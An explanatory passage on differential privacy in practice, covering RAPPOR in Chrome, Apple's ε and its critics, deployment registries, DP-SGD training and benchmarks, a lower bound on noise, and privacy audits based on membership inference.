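The permanent step determines ε. Two homepages differ in at most four bits, two from each. Each bit can change the probability of a stored row by at most a factor of 62.5/37.5, or 5/3, and four bits give a factor of about 7.7, so ε is about 2.04. That limit holds even against an attacker who collects reports for years and works out the stored row exactly. For an eavesdropper who sees only one report, ε is 0.53. Many homepages share the same two positions, which makes guessing harder still, but the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the homepages the attacker is choosing between share no positions.

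### Decoding the totals

After both rounds of noise, a true 1 is reported as 1 in 65.625% of cases and a true 0 is reported as 1 in 59.375%, a gap of 6.25 percentage points. If 60% of reports have a 1 in some position, the true share of browsers with that bit set is about (60 − 59.375)/6.25, or 10%.

Several homepages can set the same bit, so Google's analysts also needed a list of candidate homepages. They knew which bits each candidate would set, and used regression to find the mixture of candidates that best explained the totals. To distinguish homepages that shared bits, they divided the browsers into 32 groups with different hash functions, since two homepages that collide in one group rarely collide in the others. The analysts can later test new candidates on the old reports without further loss of privacy, because this is post-processing.

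Erlingsson and colleagues applied the method to reports from about 14 million Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate homepage addresses were common enough to detect, but these accounted for about 85% of the total. They included 31 unexpected homepages, some possibly set by malicious software. A homepage needed roughly 14,000 users to be detected.

### Why local noise needs so many users

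Rare answers are hard to detect because the error in a local count grows with the square root of the number of users. The table shows the easiest case, in which each category has its own bit, each user reports once, and ε is ln 3, as in the coin-flipping survey. The typical error is about 2√N for N reports. The figures for the smallest detectable share come from the RAPPOR paper.

| Reports | Typical error in a count | Smallest count the analyst can detect | As a share of users |
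|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 200,000 | 1 million | 0.01% |

With a hundred times as many users, the error in a count grows tenfold, so the smallest detectable share shrinks only tenfold. In a smaller trial on 10,133 Windows computers, RAPPOR identified only ten running programs, each making up at least 2.5% of the reports. One of them was a malicious program the researchers were looking for.

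### What RAPPOR's limit leaves out

The permanent row protects a value that stays the same. If Chrome asked people for their age in days, each day would produce a new row, and the rows together would reveal the age. People who use several devices also produce several rows, and a company could deliberately ask the same person to take part more than once. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also recommend deleting old data.

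The digital rights group Access Now checked the published code, and its *Differential privacy, part 3* counts 135 statistics that Chrome could report through RAPPOR. For 107 of them, ε was 2.04 for one report and 4.39 in total for any one value. The other 28 had weaker protection, with ε at 3.15 and 7.78. These totals were permanent, but each statistic had its own, even when two statistics revealed the same thing. For instance, Chrome reported a website's address when the site offered to install its app, and again if the user dismissed the offer. The two reports revealed the same visit, with a combined ε higher than either total. Access Now still judged the system good for privacy in practice, because none of the statistics were very sensitive and Chrome would probably have sent them without noise otherwise.

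Chrome no longer uses RAPPOR. It did so from 2014 to 2019, according to Mironov's *Differential Privacy in the Industry*. A 2018 code change, *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, moved the statistics on two web features to another measurement system. The last of the RAPPOR code seems to have been removed by early 2021, according to a forum post, *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*. The poster could find no explanation from Google. Meanwhile, Google was expanding its use of differential privacy in Maps and its voice assistant, as it reported in *How we’re helping developers with differential privacy*.

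### Apple's system

Apple uses local differential privacy to learn which emoji people type, which words its keyboard should suggest and which websites drain the battery. Only people who agree to share usage data take part. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how a phone reports an emoji. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random, which turns the emoji into a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1. It then flips each bit with a probability of about 12%, which gives ε = 4, and later sends the row to Apple.

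Finding new words is harder, because there is no list of candidates to test. There are more than 10¹⁷ possible strings of just ten English letters if capitals count separately. The phone therefore sends two noisy items, the whole word and a short fragment of it, and tags the fragment with a code computed from the whole word. Apple's server finds the popular fragments, joins those with matching codes into possible words, and counts how often people typed each one. Apple used this method to find "Despacito", the title of a hit song, and abbreviations such as "wyd". It also found many people typing "lov" and "th" because they accidentally hit a suggestion button, which added a space instead of the last letter.

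### Working out Apple's ε

Apple did not disclose ε when it announced the system in June 2016. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked it out from the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. (Aleksandra Korolova had also co-written the RAPPOR paper.) They decompiled the program, opened its database on a Mac and read its settings files. They then changed some settings to confirm that the program used the ε in the files.

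Each item that left the computer had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in the range researchers commonly use. But the software allowed several items a day, for a daily total of up to 16 across the four features Apple had first announced. One of these features, which records links into apps, did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum was 6 on a Mac and 14 on an iPhone. The software renewed the allowance every day and carried over any unused part, so the total had no upper limit and could reach 480 after 30 days.

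With ε = 16, the inequality allows an attacker's suspicion to rise from one in a million to about 90%. This is an upper bound, and most days' reports would reveal far less, but a bound this high guarantees very little privacy.

According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, Apple objected that the study's researchers had added up ε across different types of data, as if someone could link one person's records across them. It also said that people choose to take part, that it does not store IP addresses, and that it limits how long it keeps data. Apple's own article says that its server discards any link between records on arrival, so Apple can't tell whether an emoji and a website came from the same user.

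This reply is a good argument about the practical risk. Access Now agreed that even malicious Apple employees would find it nearly impossible to learn much about one person. But the argument relies on trusting Apple to delete the links, and the local model was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary. It also doesn't address how privacy loss builds up over time within a single type of data. Apple sets ε for each event, such as typing one emoji, while Tang and colleagues calculated it for everything a person sends, so both calculations can be correct. OpenDP, a Harvard-based project on differential privacy, gives the example of taxi records, where protecting each trip can hide whether someone took a particular ride but still reveal roughly how many rides they took.

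Apple published its settings more than a year after the launch. The table compares the figures Tang and colleagues found with those in a version of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* that was online in 2022. Each entry is the ε of one item multiplied by the number of items allowed per day.

| Feature | Tang and colleagues, macOS 10.12.3 | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
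| Emoji | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Lookup hints | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Links into apps | 1 × 10 = 10 | not listed |
| Websites that drain the battery | none | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Websites where people want videos to play automatically | none | 4 × 2 = 8 |

For words, emoji and lookup hints, Apple disclosed looser limits than the ones the researchers had criticised. The emoji limit alone adds up to 28 over a week. Apple also seems to have extended how long it may keep the data, from the three months that Access Now reported in 2017 to 18 months.

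Paul Francis of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems argues that Apple did not misuse differential privacy. In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, he blames researchers for overselling the idea, since a low ε can make the data useless. Apple's system satisfies the definition, which permits any ε, however large. The definition also gave outsiders a way to measure Apple's privacy promise. Netflix had told customers that it removed identifying information, and researchers could refute that only by finding people in the data. Tang and colleagues could check Apple's promise without identifying any users. They found the ε for each report, multiplied it by the number of reports and compared the result with what their field considered safe.

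Apple still uses the method and has extended it. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) lists ε = 1 for a system that picks key photos in its Photos app. MacStories reports that Apple also uses differential privacy to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Apple polls phones on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and each phone sometimes returns a random answer instead of the true one. Hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it.

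### A public register of ε values

Researchers shouldn't have to decompile a product to learn its ε. In 2019, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in *Differential Privacy in Practice*. They had interviewed people who build these systems and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They hoped that if organisations published their choices, others could learn from them and the public could compare them. For years the closest thing to such a registry was *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a web page kept by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines.

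In September 2025, OpenDP announced a registry of differential privacy deployments, with 21 deployments according to the announcement, *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. The Irish company Oblivious had already built a prototype. In *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) designed a standard format for the entries and tested it with people who work on such systems. The registry covers more than ε because an ε of 4, without a unit of privacy or a time period, would not have made the Apple dispute any easier to settle.

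NIST may take over hosting the registry. Its draft report, *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025), was open for public comment until December 2025, and Howarth's timeline scheduled the launch of a NIST-hosted version for about August 2026. Participation is voluntary, and organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office supply their own entries, as Harvard SEAS reports in *Privacy goes public*. An entry therefore records what an organisation says it does, and checking whether the software matches still takes the kind of work Tang and colleagues did on a Mac.

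## Training neural networks with private gradient descent

Google and Apple collected counts, and the sensitivity of a count is easy to find. A neural network depends on its data in a far more complicated way. It turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the computer picks a small batch of training examples and measures the network's error on each one, called the loss. It then calculates each example's gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It averages these gradients over the batch and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, which tends to reduce the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands of times.

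*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) limits each example's influence at every step of training, using a method now known as DP-SGD. A more obvious approach is to add noise to the final parameters, as a census office would to a count. That noise would have to match the furthest that one example could move the parameters, over all possible training sets, and nobody has a useful bound on that distance for a deep network. One extra example changes the first step, so every other example has a slightly different gradient at the second step, and the differences can grow from there. The paper points out that noise based on a very cautious bound would ruin the model.

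### Clipping and noise

One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

1. Pick a batch at random, giving each training example the same small chance q of being in it.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient's length (its norm) is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
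6. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

Take a network with two parameters, a batch of two examples and a clipping threshold of C = 1. The first example has the gradient (2.4, 3.2), whose length is 4, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), whose length is 0.5, so it stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). Without the first example it would be (0.3, −0.4), so the first example moves the sum by a distance of 1. No example can move it further than that. Without clipping, the first example would have moved the sum by 4, and an example with a larger gradient would have moved it further.

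With σ = 1, the noise on each parameter is about as large as the whole sum, so this step would be nearly useless. The noise stays the same size in a batch of 4,000, but the clipped gradients can then add up to a length of 4,000, so private training works better with large batches.

The privacy proof doesn't depend on what the network learns, or on whether it learns anything. Clipping limits the sensitivity of the gradient sum to C, and the noise is proportional to C. Updating the parameters is post-processing, so the next step starts from parameters that are already private, and composition covers the whole run. The proof also holds when an attacker has tampered with the training data. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training method, inspects the final parameters and controls every training example except the one being protected. They wanted to cover models stored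 on phones, where anyone can inspect the software.

The proof requires that each gradient depend on a single example. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, breaks this rule. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses substitutes that either normalise each picture separately or add noise to the averages.

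Even before noise is added, clipping can make the average gradient point in quite a different direction from the true average if C is too small. But a larger C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### From proofs about accuracy to benchmarks

Researchers added noise to gradients before DP-SGD. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013), in *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*, ran noisy SGD on small batches that did not overlap, so each example was used in only one step. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, picked one random example per step and took about n² steps for n examples, so the same example could come up many times.

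Bassily and colleagues proved that their method was accurate as well as private. For any dataset, their model's expected excess loss over the best possible model grew roughly in proportion to √p/ε, where p is the number of parameters. This improved on earlier methods by a factor of about √n, and they proved that no private algorithm could do much better. For the accuracy proof, they assumed that the loss was convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads to the bottom. They also assumed that no gradient could exceed a known length.

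Neither assumption holds for deep networks, because their loss is not convex and their gradients have no known bound. Clipping limits the size of each example's gradient, so the second assumption is unnecessary, and the privacy proof never relied on convexity. The accuracy proof did, so Abadi and colleagues had to measure accuracy on test images instead.

There was little practical demand for this work at the time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* that none of the major large-scale data analysis systems had included private SGD. They attributed this partly to its reduced accuracy.

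### Adding up ten thousand small losses

Two ideas keep ε low over a long training run. The first is amplification by sampling, which Bassily and colleagues had used. An example outside the batch can't affect the step, and an attacker doesn't know which examples were in the batch.

Suppose a step has ε = 1 for the examples in its batch, and each training example has a 1% chance of being in the batch. Let P be the probability of some outcome when Alice's example is not in the training set. If her example is in the training set, that outcome has probability at most 0.99 · P + 0.01 · e · P, about 1.017 · P. The step therefore has ε of about 0.017 for the training set as a whole, since e^0.017 is about 1.017. Song and colleagues missed this benefit because they used fixed, non-overlapping batches. Bassily and colleagues remark that random batches would have given a much better guarantee at the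 same settings.

The second idea is a better way to add up the privacy losses from each step. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a run has 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and an overall δ of one in 100,000. Basic composition would put ε in the hundreds. The best general rule of the time gave an ε of 9.34. That rule applies to any mechanism, so it can't use the exact shape of the noise.

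Abadi and colleagues invented a method that does, the moments accountant. It follows the privacy loss of each output, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability on one dataset and on its neighbour. This loss is itself random, because the output is. Most outputs have a loss near zero, and a few have a large one. For a chosen number λ, the accountant works out the average of e^(λ · loss) for one step in the worst case and takes the logarithm, α(λ). These logarithms add up, so T steps have a total of at most T · α(λ). A standard inequality for rare events turns the total into a guarantee:

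ε = (T · α(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

This is valid for any λ, so the accountant tries many and keeps the lowest ε.

For DP-SGD, α(λ) is at most about q²λ(λ + 1)/σ². In the example, q = 0.01 and σ = 4, so the total after 10,000 steps is about 0.0625 · λ(λ + 1), which is 13.1 when λ = 14. The logarithm of 1/δ is 11.5, so ε is (13.1 + 11.5)/14, or about 1.8. Computing α(λ) numerically instead of using this bound lowers ε to 1.26. Because ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, training for four times as long raises it only to 2.55. The older rule would give 24.22 for that longer run.

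The new rule improved only the provable bound, from a value that guarantees very little to one that many researchers would accept. The model was just as private under the old rule. Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments, as *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Their results are now close to exact. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that merely switching to a better accountant can look like progress in training, and ask researchers to state which one they used.

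### How ε became a rule of the contest

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two standard image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, cats and dogs. The table shows the share of test images that their networks labelled correctly, with δ set to one in 100,000.

| Dataset | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Same design without privacy |
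|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 95% | | 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | | 67% | 70% | 73% | about 80% |

For CIFAR-10, the network's first layers were trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images treated as public, and only the last layers were trained on the private images. The best non-private networks at the time reached about 96.5% accuracy.

These numbers let machine learning researchers compare private training methods in a familiar way, by test accuracy at a fixed ε, often 8. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to fix ε and δ and then choose the noise, batch size and number of steps that give the best accuracy.

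De and colleagues raised the record accuracy for private training on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 81.4% at ε = 8, without using outside data. Many researchers had expected large networks to do badly, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. With a million parameters, C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000. De and colleagues used a 40-layer network anyway and combined several modest improvements. One was to make several altered copies of each picture, for instance by flipping or cropping it, and average the copies' gradients before clipping. This gave the network more varied training data without weakening the privacy guarantee, because each picture still contributed only one clipped gradient.

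The contest also encouraged a shortcut. De and colleagues tried many settings on the same data without counting the privacy loss from those trials. They disclosed this, and the omission does no harm with public photographs. But a hospital that tuned its model on patient records in the same way would have a higher total ε than it reported. Abadi and colleagues had already noted that the privacy loss from every trial can be added to the total, and that better methods exist when only the winning model matters.

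Without outside data, De and colleagues reached only 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs. They also trained a network without privacy on JFT-4B, an even larger collection, and then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. That network scored 86.7% at the same ε and still scored 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy. The guarantee protects people whose pictures are in the ImageNet data, but not those whose pictures are in JFT-4B.

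### What the scores leave out

Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether such scores are a good guide to results on the data people want to protect. Unlike medical scans, photographs of cats and ships resemble the public pictures used to pretrain the networks. Tramèr and Kamath then joined Mokhtari and colleagues to test this on two medical collections, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and EyePACS (photographs of retinas from people with varying degrees of diabetic eye disease).

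A network pretrained on ImageNet classified 94.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at ε = 1. For the medical images, Mokhtari and colleagues used a different score, with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect model. The same type of network scored 78.5% on the X-rays and about 70% on the retinal images. De and colleagues' improvements helped fairly consistently on CIFAR-10 but inconsistently on the medical images. Using altered copies of each picture generally improved results on the X-rays and worsened them on the retinal images.

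Noise sometimes explains only a small part of the gap between private and non-private results. On the retinas, the best private network scored 81% at ε = 8. The same network scored 84% without privacy, and the best published non-private result was 95%. The choice of ε matters more when ε is very small. Raising it from 1 to 3 improved this network's score by about ten points, and raising it from 3 to 8 added less than two.

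Mokhtari and colleagues proposed better benchmarks with a public leaderboard. They ask whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2. Nobody can answer that, so they suggest that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8. Entries must also state what public data the researchers used. Scores must be reproducible, as on an ordinary leaderboard, but people also need to check the privacy proofs, because mistakes in them are common. Each entry counts as unverified until somebody has done so.

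The unit of privacy can still be overlooked. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient, and the standard definition protects one image. By the rule for group privacy, a patient with several X-rays has a weaker guarantee than the reported ε indicates.

Recent papers show that results are hard to compare even at the same ε. *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (2025) reports nearly 65% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. That is lower than De and colleagues' score three years earlier, but the network was much smaller. At ε = 1, the method reached about 54%, compared with 46% for the next-best method on the same network. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) also fixes ε at 8 and compares ways of taking the training step. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports up to 72.8% on CIFAR-10 from scratch, but notes that its table mixes different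 networks and accountants.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56% for DP-SGD. But its method protects only the images, while DP-SGD also protects their labels. In a medical dataset, the label may be the diagnosis, which is usually what the patient most wants to hide. The paper is clear about this difference, but a leaderboard that listed only ε and accuracy would omit it.

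### Accuracy for small groups

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that private training tends to reduce accuracy more for groups with few examples in the training data.

The way DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise may explain this. Suppose a batch of 1,000 has 10 examples from a small group, and C = 1. However badly the network does on those 10, their gradients can add up to a length of at most 10, while the other 990 can reach 990. The noise is the same for both. Clipping adds to the small group's disadvantage because it shrinks long gradients, which tend to come from examples the network gets badly wrong. In ordinary training, a few examples with very large errors can pull the network towards handling them correctly.

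Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that hardly depends on any one person cannot depend much on three or four people either, so it can't learn a pattern that only they show. Compared with ordinary training, differential privacy adds the most protection for people with unusual data, and the model learns the least about what makes them unusual. The loss barely changes benchmark accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and the model's accuracy on that group falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by 0.4 points.

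### Computing cost and everyday use

DP-SGD can also need far more memory than ordinary training. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, which the computer can calculate without storing each one separately. DP-SGD has to calculate the length of each gradient before adding the gradients together, and the simplest version stores every gradient in full. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes, so a batch of 512 would take about 2 terabytes.

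Programmers avoid most of this by going through the network twice. The first pass finds only the length of each example's gradient, working one layer at a time. The computer then multiplies each example's loss by C divided by that length, or leaves the loss unchanged if the length is at most C. Shrinking a loss shrinks its gradient by the same factor, so the second pass produces the sum of clipped gradients directly. A refinement called ghost clipping finds the lengths in many kinds of layer without forming each example's gradient.

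Ghost clipping's memory use grows with the square of the text's length, which is a problem for language models that read 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Ullah and colleagues therefore estimate each gradient's length from a few random projections. For the largest layer of a language model with a billion parameters, this reduced memory use by up to 40% and halved the computation. However, an estimate can be too low, which gives an example more influence than C allows. They therefore had to write a new privacy proof that accounts for these errors, and found that training needs only slightly more noise.

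Software libraries now handle most of these details. Google has published TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy, and Meta has published Opacus. A programmer can use them to make an ordinary training script private with a few changes, if no layer of the network mixes examples.

Google uses a variant of DP-SGD for next-word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Each phone calculates an update from its owner's typing, and the privacy guarantee covers everything that phone contributes, rather than one sentence. Phones take part only when they are idle, charging and online, so Google can't pick them truly at random and can't rely on amplification by sampling. The variant instead adds noise that partly cancels out from one round to the next.

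Other projects accept a much higher ε. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, used Opacus to fine-tune a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters on the private code of JetBrains, a software company. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the total noise. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.68, the private one 0.73 and a non-private one 0.75. The privacy budget ran out early, so the private model used only 80,000 examples, compared with 8 million for the non-private one.

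The private model's ε was about 30. Since e^30 is roughly ten trillion, the differential privacy inequality alone guarantees almost nothing. Grigorenko and colleagues argue that the protection is good in practice, because a membership inference attack that worked well on the non-private model did only somewhat better than guessing on the private one. This result covers only one attack, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because the private model was also trained on a hundredth as much data. JetBrains used the model only for research.

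### A lower limit on the noise

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that if the noise multiplier σ is below a certain level, a standard worst-case attacker can do much better than guessing. This raises the question of whether DP-SGD can ever be both very private and very accurate.

The analysis covers a single pass through the data, which the computer shuffles and divides into M batches. The attacker sees the noisy result of every step and knows everyone's clipped gradients except Alice's. Subtracting those gradients leaves only noise from each step, except that one unknown step also contains Alice's gradient if her example was in the data. After rescaling, the attacker has M random numbers from a standard bell curve, and Alice's presence would raise one of them by 1/σ.

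The attacker looks at the largest number. Among M draws of pure noise, the largest is typically a little below √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is bigger than that, Alice's number tends to stand out. This gives the threshold in the theorem:

σ = 1/√(2 ln M).

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is about 0.29. If σ is below this threshold, the attacker can miss Alice at most half the time when she is there and raise a false alarm at most 12% of the time when she isn't. For someone who guesses, the two error rates add up to 100%. The threshold falls very slowly as the dataset grows. It is 0.24 for ImageNet with batches of 256, and still 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion pictures. Ertan and van Dijk prove a slightly weaker version for batches drawn at random, where Alice's example has about a 37% chance of never coming up during the pass.

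The JetBrains model, for example, was trained for about 156 steps with σ = 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.31 for that many steps. The theorem therefore rules out strong worst-case privacy for this model, which fits its ε of 30.

Reaching the threshold isn't enough for good privacy, either. With σ exactly at the threshold on CIFAR-10, Ertan and van Dijk calculate that ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25. This much noise already lowers accuracy. After 25 passes, a network scored 82.2% without noise or clipping and 43.4% with both. A text classifier's accuracy fell less, from 91.4% to 82.6%.

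The theorem is sound, but the accuracy results depend heavily on the training settings. Ertan and van Dijk kept most of the settings they had chosen for a network without noise, and they say that they weren't aiming for the best possible accuracy. Accuracy fell most with small batches. With batches of 512, it was 61.9% after 25 passes, even though σ was slightly higher. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,000 and σ = 6, more than thirteen times the threshold of about 0.44 for that batch size. They still reached 73%, with the help of pretrained layers. Training worked with so much noise because the batches were large. After dividing by the batch size, the noise on each parameter was 0.0015 times C, compared with 0.0023 times C for σ = 0.29 and batches of 128. So the theorem sets a minimum for σ, but it does not show that a σ above the minimum must make a model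 inaccurate.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who sees the result of every training step and knows every gradient except Alice's. Most attackers see only the finished model, and hardly any know all the other gradients. The theorem also assumes that Alice's gradient is always at least as long as C, which is not true of many examples. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the standard threat model rather than to DP-SGD as an algorithm. They suggest studying definitions that protect typical data or assume a less powerful attacker.

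Such definitions would allow less noise, but they share the weakness that Steinke and Ullman found in average-case privacy. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, the company that runs the server may well see every update. A designer who assumed that attackers see only the finished model would need a separate proof of privacy against that company, or would have to trust it.

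## Testing whether private training keeps its promise

The privacy proof for DP-SGD puts an upper limit on ε for the algorithm as written. It doesn't show whether a programmer's code follows the algorithm, or how much a real attacker could learn from the model. Researchers study both questions with privacy audits, in which they attack a training method many times and use the attack's success rate to calculate a lower limit on the true ε. If this lower limit is above the proven upper limit, the proof or the code is wrong. When the two limits are close, a better proof couldn't lower the upper limit by much.

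### The membership inference game

Most audits use membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Anyone who can extract Alice's record from a model can also tell that the model was trained on it, so a defence that prevents membership inference prevents extraction too. The audit is a game between an attacker and a challenger, who trains the model.

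1. The attacker picks a dataset D and one extra example, known as a canary.
2. The challenger secretly flips a coin and trains a model either on D alone or on D plus the canary.
3. The challenger shows the attacker the finished model or, in some versions, the result of every training step.
4. The attacker guesses whether the canary was in the data.

A simple attacker measures the model's loss on the canary and guesses that the canary was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold, since models usually have lower loss on examples they were trained on.

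After many rounds, the auditor calculates two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says "in" when the canary was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker says it when the canary wasn't. Let S be the set of all models that would make the attacker say "in". The TPR is the probability of S with the canary, and the FPR is its probability without. The two datasets are neighbours, so the definition of differential privacy requires

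TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Applying the same argument to the answer "out" gives a second lower limit on ε, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and the auditor keeps the larger of the two.

Suppose the attacker says "in" for 400 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and for 100 of 1,000 trained without it. The ratio is 4, which suggests an ε of at least ln 4, or about 1.4. Some of the difference could be luck, so auditors use a low estimate of the true positive rate and a high estimate of the false positive rate. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 37% and the false positive rate is at most 12%, so ε is at least 1.1. If the developer had promised ε = 1, this audit would refute the promise.

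The number of trials limits what an audit can prove. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversary Instantiation* that even an attacker who is never wrong in 1,000 trials can only show that ε is at least 5.6.

### Attackers of increasing power

Nasr, Song and their co-authors played this game against DP-SGD with six attackers. The weakest added an ordinary example and could only query the finished model. When models were trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with a proven ε of 4, this attacker said "in" for 1.7% of those trained with the example and 0.2% of those trained without it. After allowing for luck, these rates gave a lower limit on ε of only 0.31.

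Either the proof was far too cautious or the attack was weak. To find out which, the researchers gave the attacker more of the powers the proof allows. One attacker designed a canary to disturb the model as much as possible. Letting the attacker also see every intermediate model helped only slightly, while letting it change the canary at each step helped more. A stronger attacker inserted a gradient directly instead of a canary image.

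The strongest attacker also chose the rest of the dataset, labeling each example with whatever the untrained network already predicted so that its gradient was zero. The attacker then set the size of the training steps to zero so that these gradients stayed at zero. Nobody would train a model like this, but the proof covers it, and the lower limit on ε rose to 3.6. For years, better accounting had let researchers prove a lower ε for the same model. This audit showed that better accounting could lower it little further unless researchers changed the algorithm or assumed a weaker attacker.

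*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures can leak this much too, when the attacker sees every step and can insert a gradient. Earlier audits relied on observing very rare outputs, with probabilities near δ. Because DP-SGD's noise follows a bell curve, the new audit can estimate the curve's centre and width from common outputs, then calculate the probabilities of rare ones. Each training step also counts as a separate observation, so two training runs were enough instead of thousands.

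An attacker who sees only the finished model did much worse in earlier tests. But Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) showed in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that much of this gap came from weak attacks. The privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so they chose ones that made the canary's effect easy to see. A hospital that chooses its own starting parameters doesn't face quite this attacker, though one that fine-tunes a model from the internet lets a stranger choose them.

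| Audit | What the attacker can do | Proven ε | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Add an ordinary example, query the finished model | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Choose the dataset, insert gradients, see every step | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Insert gradients, see every step | 8 | 7.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Add a canary, see the finished model | 8 | about 1.6 |
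| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024 | Add a canary, choose the starting parameters, see the finished model | 10 | 5.0 |

The last figure is for the full CIFAR-10 dataset. With only 1,000 pictures, the limit was almost 7.

### Auditing with one training run

Even two training runs are too many for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run because it uses many canaries at once. The auditor flips a separate coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, then trains the model. The auditor next scores each canary, for example by giving higher scores to canaries with lower loss. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest-scoring canaries and "out" for the lowest-scoring ones, and can skip the rest.

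If training is private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1. But the guesses aren't independent, because they all depend on the same model. Treating the canaries as one group doesn't help, because group privacy would multiply ε by the number of canaries. Steinke and his co-authors prove that, because the coins are independent, a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than if the challenger had answered separately about each canary by randomised response, apart from a small term for δ.

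With 1,000 guesses and ε = 1, for instance, the auditor has less than a 5% chance of getting more than 770 right. An auditor who gets 800 right can conclude that ε is at least about 1.16.

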